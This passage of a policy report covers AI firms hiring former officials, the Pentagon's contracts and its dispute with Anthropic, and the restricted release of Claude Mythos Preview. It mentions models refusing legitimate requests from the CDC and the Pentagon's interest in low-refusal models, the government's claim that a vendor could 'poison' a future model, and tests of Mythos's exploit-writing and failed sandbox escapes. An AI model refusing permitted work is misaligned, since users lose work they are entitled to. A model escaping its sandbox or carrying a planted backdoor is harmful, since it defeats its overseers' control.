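| Section 207(a)(1) | Trying to influence any federal agency or court on a specific matter, such as a contract, that the person worked on personally and substantially | Permanent | Never |
| Section 207(a)(2) | The same, for specific matters that were only under the person's official responsibility in their last year | 2 years | September 2028 |
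| Section 207(c) | Trying to influence the old department on any matter | 1 year | September 2027 |
| Section 207(f) | Representing a foreign government to US officials, or advising it, in order to influence a US decision | 1 year | September 2027 |
| Section 1045 | Lobbying senior officials on Defense Department matters, including preparatory work | 1 or 2 years, by rank | September 2028 |
| Procurement Integrity Act | Taking pay from a contractor after playing certain key roles in a contract of more than $10 million with it | 1 year | September 2027, if it applies |

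According to DeLacy (2018), a lawyer at Holland & Knight, the length of the section 1045 lobbying bar depends on rank. It lasts two years for three- and four-star officers and for civilians at level III or higher of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top federal appointees. It lasts one year for one- and two-star officers and for civilians at levels IV and V. The secretary of the Army is at level II, so Driscoll faces the two-year bar. The Pentagon applies the section through an instruction, *Prohibition of Lobbying Activity by Former DoD Senior Officials* (Department of Defense, 2020).

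Section 1045 also covers more of the Pentagon than the one-year rule in section 207, which can apply only to the part of the department where a person worked (Inside Political Law, 2018). Under the one-year rule, for example, a retired Army general might be free to contact the Navy. But that limit doesn't apply to officials on the Executive Schedule, so even Driscoll's one-year bar covers the whole department, including the NSA.

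### Advice behind the scenes

Section 207(c) restricts contact but allows most advice. A former official can tell a colleague whom to call, what that person cares about and how to word the request, and the colleague can then make the call. Mondaq's *What All Defense Contractors Should Know About New DOD-Specific Lobbying Restrictions* identifies such background support as the main difference between section 207(c) and section 1045, which forbids it when it supports lobbying of the Pentagon.

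Advice can still count as contact if the official on the other side knows who gave it. Federal ethics regulations, reproduced by CustomsMobile, give the example of a former employee who writes a report that a client then submits to her old agency. She has communicated with the agency even though she didn't sign the report, because it carries her firm's name and she expects people in the industry and the agency to know that she wrote it. By the same logic, Driscoll could be in trouble if OpenAI's sales staff told a general, as he intended, that "Dan thinks you should buy this."

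Section 1045 borrows its definition of lobbying from the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which covers planning and research done for use in a lobbying contact. Whether Driscoll may give a piece of advice therefore depends on its purpose. He may teach OpenAI's engineers how an infantry brigade handles supplies to help them build a better product, but he may not prepare notes for a meeting at which OpenAI will try to persuade an assistant secretary of defense to buy it. The same conversation could serve both purposes, and an outsider would find it very hard to tell which one Driscoll had in mind.

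Section 1045 is stricter than section 207 but has weaker enforcement. Violating section 207 can lead to prison, while section 1045 has no enforcement provisions or penalties of its own, according to the legal alert *Strict New DOD Revolving Door Prohibitions Effective Now*. The alert left open whether the Pentagon could suspend or exclude a contractor whose employee violated section 1045. That possibility might concern OpenAI more than a fine would, since exclusion could end all of its Pentagon business.

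IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, criticised section 1045 as too restrictive. It called the ban on behind-the-scenes support an "overly broad and ineffective tool" for preventing the misuse of inside information. It also objected that the section limits contact with many organisations where former defence officials have probably never had a relationship to exploit. IDA's criticism of the ban on behind-the-scenes support seems partly right, because the ban depends on the purpose of private conversations and so will mostly bind people who were already inclined to obey it. But without the ban, a former official could direct a campaign to lobby old colleagues and leave it to others to contact them.

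### What Driscoll may do for OpenAI

Until September 2027, Driscoll cannot ask anyone in the Defense Department for official action on OpenAI's behalf. That includes a colonel who runs a software programme and an NSA official who decides how to classify a model's hacking ability. The next year, he could probably approach the colonel, because the Lobbying Disclosure Act covers political appointees and generals but not most career staff. He would still have to wait until September 2028 to approach the general above the colonel.

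Driscoll could face a longer ban on representing OpenAI to the government over its classified-network agreement. The ban is permanent if he worked on the agreement personally and substantially as Army secretary, and lasts two years if it merely fell under his official responsibility during his last year in the post. It may be that neither ban applies, because OpenAI made the agreement with the Defense Department as a whole and not with the Army. The answer depends on what Driscoll did in early 2026, which no public account covers.

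Driscoll's work with allies is much freer. From his first day, he can advise a European defence ministry on how to use OpenAI's models. But until September 2027, he cannot help the ministry win a decision from Washington, such as permission to receive a restricted technology.

The law allows Driscoll to lobby Congress for OpenAI immediately, even about the defence budget, and ABC News reported that he has good relationships in both parties. He may also approach the Commerce Department about model testing or export controls, provided that the matter doesn't concern the Pentagon. The same condition applies to the White House. He could talk to Vice President JD Vance, a friend and former law school classmate, on OpenAI's behalf about AI legislation, but not about a Pentagon contract.

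These gaps suit Driscoll well. His reported conflict with Hegseth probably made him a poor lobbyist at the Pentagon anyway, and his best political connections are in places where the law restricts him least. POGO, a watchdog that has long criticised the defence industry, wrote of section 1045 more generally that "plenty is still permitted" for departing senior officials. Even at the Pentagon, they can make some written submissions and public comments.

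### Expertise or access

The companies have a good argument for hiring at least some of these people. Foreign governments want to steal their models, and few people outside intelligence agencies have much experience stopping professional spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. In August 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. It told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs, and warned that foreign states might pressure employees after they join.

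Companies also hire former officials for classified work, since these hires often have the necessary clearances or can regain them quickly. They also know how agencies buy software and which promises a military customer can't rely on. An engineer who has never seen a classified network could easily design something no agency can use.

But these arguments don't justify every hire equally. Counterespionage explains why OpenAI wanted Mahairas, but it does little to explain why the company hired Driscoll, whose published duties concern allies, modernisation and advice, not protecting OpenAI's secrets. Driscoll knows what an army needs, but OpenAI could also learn much of that from retired officers who lack his political connections.

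Critics think companies hire former officials for their connections. Gwanhoo Lee, who chairs the information technology and analytics department at American University's business school, told Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, that OpenAI hires important officials to strengthen its relationship and its business with government. In *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, Dardari (2026) of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, describes such hiring as one of the industry's tools for getting weak regulation and "lucrative contracts". The group also keeps a list of former Biden officials who have moved into AI, which Beaty (2026) began in August with *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*. The list covers only part of the problem, since Driscoll, Ball and Liddell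 all served under Trump.

The hope of a future job could also affect officials while they are still in government. Someone who expects to work for an AI company might avoid antagonizing it, even if no one offers a bribe or mentions a job. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* calls this the "gravitational pull" of private employment. Federal ethics law requires officials to step aside from matters that affect a company once they start negotiating a job with it, but the law can do little about officials who have only thought about applying.

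Driscoll's record shows how hard it is to tell whether the hope of a company job influenced an official's decisions. As Army secretary he pushed the Pentagon to buy commercial software instead of ordering custom-built systems, according to Rogelberg. That policy helps companies like OpenAI. He also wanted cheaper drones and less red tape for the companies that make them, and an army has good reasons to want all of these things. A sincere reformer could have made the same decisions as an official hoping for a job in technology, so the policy is very weak evidence that OpenAI, or any other company, influenced him.

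Former officials evidently can't guarantee a company good treatment, which counts against the simplest version of the critics' argument. By early 2026 Anthropic had Chhabra on staff, Fontaine on its trust and a council of former officials, and the Pentagon still broke with it. A critic could reply that Chhabra and Cohen had served under Biden and so had little influence with Trump's Pentagon. If so, companies have a reason to hire from whichever party is in power, and OpenAI's choice of Driscoll fits that pattern.

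Better evidence would come from records that already exist or that the companies could easily create:

- **Job talks.** Senior officials must tell their ethics office when they begin negotiating with a private employer. The date of Driscoll's first discussion with OpenAI, and a list of the decisions he stepped aside from, would show whether his public duties and his job search overlapped.
- **Meetings.** Official calendars would show whether companies got more meetings with an agency after hiring its former staff, and whether the new employee attended.
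- **Work done.** If Driscoll spends most of his time with engineers and on allied projects, the case for expertise is stronger. If he mostly introduces executives to politicians, the critics are right about him.
- **Pay.** A bonus tied to government sales would suggest that OpenAI values his contacts at least partly for the revenue they bring.
- **Agency decisions.** Researchers could compare contracts and test results before and after a company hires from an agency, using other companies as a control. A sudden improvement for the hiring company, without a better product, would support the critics.

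The Pentagon may already hold an ethics opinion on Driscoll. According to POGO, a 2008 law requires it to keep a central database of such opinions on former staff who join defence contractors, and to retain each one for at least five years. Contractors must make sure that the people they hire have asked for an opinion. Driscoll's would probably list the matters he worked on and the contacts he must avoid, and OpenAI could ask him to publish it.

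## Pentagon contracts and the dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The four companies would build agentic systems, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, for "key national security missions", as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). The Pentagon did not name the missions. Most public information about the contracts comes from The Intercept, which sued the Pentagon, obtained more than 400 pages of documents and reported on them in September 2026. By then the Pentagon and Anthropic had disagreed over terms for the project's next stage, and the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

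### What the companies agreed to do

The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", in areas including combat, intelligence and logistics. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) shows that they also agreed to advise the Pentagon. All four contracts have an information-sharing clause under which the Pentagon may give the companies test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies comment on those plans and brief officials on how their models perform and what the companies expect to be able to build next. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI.

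Engineers and policy experts from each company are also supposed to run tabletop exercises with the Pentagon, talking through a simulated crisis. Another duty is "risk forecasting", or predicting the dangers of models the companies have not yet released. National security policy staff would be obvious candidates for this work, but The Intercept's account does not identify the people or their departments.

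Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. Khlaaf found that their forecasts offered little evidence and tended to focus on risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, is similarly concerned that industry leaders help shape the testing and oversight of technology in which they have a financial stake. The Pentagon has good reason to ask developers for forecasts, because they know a new model's abilities before anyone else does. Those forecasts are useful as long as someone with no stake in the sale checks them.

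Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, thinks the contracts cast doubt on the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI later announced, because both had already agreed to refine their models for areas that included "autonomous systems". That phrase is too broad to prove much, since it covers supply drones and programs that patch computers as well as weapons that choose their own targets. The government also blacked out the descriptions of work added to the contracts later, so the redacted contracts don't show how far the companies went with autonomous systems.

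### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic was already a trusted supplier in July 2025. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest public account of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025, and had granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

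Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser rules than it gave its commercial customers. By January 2026 the Pentagon was allowed to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and do some kinds of intelligence collection. The contract banned using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either ban and could not see the Pentagon's prompts.

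The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI portal. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. From December to March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

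Anthropic barred the use of Claude for autonomous warfare because it thought Claude could not yet do this reliably and a mistake could be grave. Its ban on surveillance reflected two concerns: that AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept these limits.

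On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" wording in every department contract for AI services. In a speech three days later, quoted by LexBlog, he said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei also argued his side publicly, in a long essay in January and a newspaper interview on 12 February.

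### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Sarah Heck, who became Anthropic's head of public policy the next month, also attended, and the government did not dispute her account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

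Judge Lin later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security. Heck's presence is the clearest sign in the court's account that policy staff were involved. Amodei handled the emails himself, and the role of Tarun Chhabra's national security policy team is not known.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and went much further, barring any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

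The paperwork came afterwards, beginning with a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation and that the company had become hostile in the press. But on the morning of 4 March he wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest contract draft.

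### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic received two letters on 4 March, each based on a different law, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. It had to challenge them in different courts, which is why one court could strike down a designation in August and another could uphold one in September.

| | First designation | Second designation |
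|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of title 10, from a 2010 measure on the Pentagon's sensitive IT systems | Section 4713 of title 41, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage it covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
| Early ruling | Blocked the designation on 26 March | Refused to block it on 8 April |
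| Main ruling | Struck it down on 27 August | Upheld it 2–1 on 25 September |

Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Much of the evidence came from officials' own words. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons its risk level had risen. Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond, and that the company didn't fit a law written for adversaries who sabotage military systems. Section 3252 also did not allow Hegseth to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

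The government's technical case had weakened by then. Anthropic showed, and the government did not dispute, that it could not reach, change or switch off a model after the Pentagon had installed it. The government stopped relying on the danger of a shutdown and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so its remaining objection was that it did not trust Anthropic. Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it, and that the government had not explained anywhere in its file why such tests would miss a poisoned one.

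The appeals court in Washington had seemed likely to side with the Pentagon since the spring. At a hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao asked whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, and said that an unpredictable model from a supplier the government distrusted might be enough to justify the supply-risk label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on 3 June, and Anthropic filed a second petition, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026). Also in June, the Commerce Department issued a separate export control order against two Anthropic models.

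Katsas and Rao then ruled for the Pentagon in September, over a dissent by Judge Karen Henderson. The majority found "ample support" for finding that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a national security risk of the kind the 2018 law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

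Katsas's concern could still be valid despite Lin's finding that Anthropic has no off switch, because a model can refuse a request through its training alone. This had already happened in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was not using Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A refusal during combat would be far more serious. But every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the risk is a better reason to test models carefully than to single out Anthropic.

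On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), published that day, predicted that it would probably agree to. The prediction is based on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings for the executive.

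Lin's judgment blocked the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic, but at the start of December 2026 the Pentagon could still exclude Claude from its own systems, including those that contractors run for it. Defence officials have insisted that the two designations are separate. They told the appeals court in September that Lin's ruling did not help Anthropic's case there, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

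### Who should decide on lawful military use

The Pentagon's best argument rests on democratic accountability. Voters choose the president, Congress makes the laws, and courts can hold officials to them, but nobody elected Amodei. If each supplier could forbid lawful uses it disliked, a commander would have to follow several companies' rules as well as the law, and the companies could change those rules at any contract renewal. The Washington Examiner opinion article *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy* compared Anthropic's position to Boeing selling the military a fighter jet with a list of targets the military may not bomb.

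Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made a more careful version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but argued that the military can't base its plans on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. As an example, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. If that is right, the Pentagon had good reason to object, since a combat unit can't wait for a company to respond. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond the two limits.

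Anthropic's best argument is that a seller may refuse to supply a product for uses it believes are unsafe. If Anthropic is wrong about Claude, the Pentagon can buy from a developer that disagrees. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The Boeing comparison works less well against the ban on autonomous weapons, because aircraft makers do set limits on speed and load, which are dangerous for pilots to exceed. A developer that has tested a model likewise knows where it fails.

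This reasoning applies less well to surveillance. Part of Anthropic's objection was that the law had fallen behind the technology, and a legislature has a better claim than a company to decide how to update the law. Anthropic can reply that Congress had not updated it, and that declining to take part is a much smaller step than making policy for everyone.

Anthropic may also have had a constitutional argument that it did not use. In 303 Creative v. Elenis (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites whose message the designer rejected. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, reasoned that the Pentagon was likewise demanding new Claude models willing to do what Anthropic opposed. The argument would be strong if Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic retrain Claude. It is weaker against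 the demand he actually made, which Anthropic could have met by deleting two bans from a contract without changing the model.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic, Thayer and Judge Lin all accept that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. The democratic argument justifies that choice, but not forbidding a defence contractor to use Claude for its payroll.

### OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

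OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed". He said it reflected OpenAI's principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). OpenAI also announced a limit on high-stakes automated decisions.

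OpenAI's limits sounded a lot like Anthropic's, but the wording it published was narrower. The contract bars "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and requires that such information be handled in line with a list of existing laws and directives, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*. Monitoring with some constraints could therefore be allowed. The limit on autonomous weapons applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Lawfare, a legal affairs site, pointed out that Hegseth can rewrite department policy at any time.

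A company would also struggle to prove a breach. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* explains that a customer limited to "lawful" purposes does not break the contract by doing something that is only arguably illegal. Courts have decided too few national security cases to make clear what is illegal, especially with a new technology. The Pentagon would normally have a legal opinion supporting whatever it wanted to do, and OpenAI would have to show that the opinion was wrong.

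OpenAI tries to make up for some of this by building safeguards into the system and placing its own engineers with the customer. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* quotes a defence of the deal, which holds that these safeguards need not be perfect because mass surveillance takes so many requests that even a filter that misses some would get in the way. This is a good point about bulk use, but it does not apply to a single strike. A critic replied that technical safeguards with no legal backing may not last against a customer whose officials say that no company will dictate terms to them.

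The contract The Intercept obtained confirms that OpenAI's engineers will work inside the military, possibly with combat commands. But it describes their job as helping government staff install and use the system. They may also watch for misuse, as OpenAI's defenders suggest. A section called "System Oversight" might show whether they do, but the government blacked out all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received on xAI and Google, though it was still waiting for their classified-network agreements.

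Another document caused more controversy. An updated contract labelled P00003 required OpenAI to test and refine "Mission Models", defined as models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the government signed a paper on 6 February agreeing to a version of P00003, but OpenAI says that the released text was an earlier draft and that it had rejected the phrase. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports how the government's account changed:

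1. The Intercept asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft.
2. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version.
3. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation.
4. Days later, the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and promised the correct one, without a date.

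A Pentagon spokesman then said that the phrase did not appear in any active contract with OpenAI. That may well be true, since agencies sometimes send out the wrong files. The Intercept also has a separate copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, which its articles disclose. But neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon supplied the final text. The 27 February agreement has the same heading about Mission Models, but everything under it is blacked out. At the least, the document containing the phrase shows that the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse.

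OpenAI suggested that its agreement was safer than Anthropic's. The wording is weaker, but OpenAI has people on site, whereas Anthropic had no way to see what the customer did. Whether OpenAI's arrangement would stop more misuse depends mostly on what those people may see and whom they can tell. In an internal memo that leaked to the press, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though Anthropic had just lost the work to OpenAI. According to Lawfare, xAI had by then accepted the Pentagon's terms without restrictions.

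The Pentagon also had plenty of other suppliers. Its May agreements included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business but not Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). SiliconANGLE counted seven companies, while the White House later counted eight.

Katrina Mulligan, whom The Intercept described as OpenAI's national security chief, defended the February deal on social media while the company and the government kept the contract private. It is unclear who negotiated its wording.

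### How the documents became public

The Freedom of Information Act, passed in 1966, lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records without giving a reason. The agency normally has 20 working days to answer. If it refuses or misses the deadline, the requester can sue, and the agency must then convince a judge that the law allows it to withhold the material. The act does not apply to private companies, so The Intercept could use it to request the contracts only from the Pentagon, not from OpenAI or Anthropic. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped with the case.

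Agencies may withhold material under nine exemptions. The Intercept reports that the government based redactions on military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, which match two of them:

- **Exemption 1** covers information that the government has properly classified to protect national defence or foreign policy. Judges can review such a decision, but they usually defer to the agency on what would cause harm.
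- **Exemption 4** covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency gets from a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use. A company no longer has to show that disclosure would do it substantial competitive harm. It is enough that the company keeps the information private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

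Agencies generally have to consult a company before they release information it may regard as confidential. This gives the company a say in what the public can read about its contract, while members of the public have to sue to challenge a decision to withhold it. Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act should protect a price or a technical method, but it is poorly suited to a clause on what the military may do with a model. Officials could still classify such a clause if it revealed how the military plans to fight.

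The Intercept published its findings on 8 September 2026, nearly 14 months after the Pentagon announced the contracts and just over six months after OpenAI's classified agreement. It did not say when it made its request or filed its lawsuit, so it is unclear how long the legal process took. The documents came too late for the argument in February and March, when readers had only the passages that OpenAI chose to publish.

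### Whether a contract clause is oversight

A company can object to a breach of its contract terms only if someone notices the breach, and Anthropic could not. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said that he did not know. Anthropic's terms ruled out autonomous warfare but not help for a human who makes the decision, so this use might have complied with them, but Anthropic had no records with which to check.

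OpenAI's engineers may be able to see more, but secrecy rules would stop them from telling the public, and perhaps from telling colleagues without clearances. OpenAI also earns money from the contract, so an engineer who sees something worrying needs a manager who is willing to risk the deal. The losses can be large. Anthropic expected the full set of bans to cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

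Refusals built into a model work without monitoring, so a model that refuses to pick targets will do so even on a network its developer can't access. This is why the Pentagon might want "minimal refusal rates", and why that phrase matters more than many of the usage terms. But models also refuse requests they should fulfill, as the CDC found, and a developer can train a limit away without changing the contract language the public has seen.

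Outsiders have little power to check the clauses. Someone the military monitored in breach of OpenAI's contract could not ordinarily sue under it, because they are not a party to it. They could sue over a violation of their constitutional rights, but only if they learned of the surveillance. The companies and the Pentagon can also amend the terms privately, as they did several times between July 2025 and February 2026.

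Congress and the Pentagon's inspector general are in a better position, because both have staff with clearances and can ask for complete documents. The law behind the first designation required Hegseth to notify congressional committees. Congress had allowed the power to be used only when there was no reasonable alternative, but his letters did not describe what milder measures the department had considered. The same committees could ask for the blacked-out pages on "System Oversight" and "Mission Models", and for the final version of P00003.

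## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview and the testing agreements

On 7 April 2026, a month after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. It gave about 50 organisations access so they could find and repair flaws in important software. Federal agencies soon wanted access too, and by the end of the month the White House was objecting to Anthropic's plan to let more companies use the model.

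### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic restricted the release mainly because of the model's hacking ability. According to the company's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model and its tests, Mythos Preview could find flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that their makers didn't yet know about, called "zero-day" flaws. It could then write exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break in, without human help. Modern systems have several layers of defence, so a single flaw is often of little use to an attacker. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, wrote that Anthropic's testers were most worried by the model's ability to combine partial exploits into a complete attack.

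No rule required Anthropic to hold the model back. It said in a footnote that the decision was not based on its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that policy, it had assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. Its main safety policy therefore did not oblige it to act on the danger that led to its most cautious release, and it could have sold the model without breaking that policy.

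In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi compared Anthropic's decision with OpenAI's 2019 decision to initially withhold the text generator GPT-2. OpenAI acted on a general worry about what people might do with GPT-2, which turned out to be harmless, whereas Anthropic had a list of working attacks.

### What the tests found

The system card reports these results on hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's previous best model.

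| Test | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35 hacking puzzles from public competitions, ten attempts at each | Solved every puzzle on every attempt |
| CyberGym | 1,507 known flaws in real open-source software, one attempt to reproduce each | Score of 0.83, against 0.67 for Opus 4.6 |
| Firefox 147 | 250 attempts to turn known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine into exploits, with some of the browser's defences removed | Used four different flaws to run its own code. Opus 4.6 could use one, and not reliably |
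| Simulated company network | An outside tester's practice network, which would take an expert more than ten hours to break into | First model to finish it |
| Simulated industrial network | A practice network of the kind that runs physical equipment | Failed |

These tests have limits because the practice networks had weak security and nobody defending them. The model failed to find any new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted programs.

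Findings in real software are better evidence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement for the access programme, reported thousands of serious flaws. One had gone unfixed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The programs' maintainers have since fixed both.

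AI companies benefit from the attention they get when they call their own products dangerous, as Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* pointed out, so outside tests matter. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reports a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that in May the institute tested a newer version, which completed one practice network in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

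Holding the model back could only delay wider access to its abilities. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that in about six months, freely downloadable models would be as good at finding flaws. A rival model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, matched Mythos Preview's abilities sooner, by early May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

### Who got access

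Anthropic named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, which it did not name in the announcement. It offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity work.

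The partners got a model with fewer safeguards than ordinary customers would. Anthropic monitored their use for misuse but did not block suspicious requests, because a defender testing a network often needs to make the same requests as an attacker. This made the choice of partners the main protection, and it failed on the day of the announcement. *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* (Lowenkron and Anderson, Bloomberg) reports that a small group from a private online forum got into the model without permission that day.

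In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explained the company's criteria more fully and announced that about 150 more organisations would join, from more than 15 countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also due to join, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

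Those are sensible criteria, but only Anthropic applied them. It decided whose software would be repaired first, and a hospital supplier or a foreign bank that it left out had no way to appeal. Anthropic again declined to name the new members, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported. It may have had a good reason, since thieves could use a list of everyone with access to work out where to look for the model. But without the names, outsiders could not check whether the choices followed the criteria or favoured good customers. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body might be better suited to run such work in the long term. In October it folded the programme into a wider one with three levels of access, for which security teams can apply.

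### What officials knew, and when

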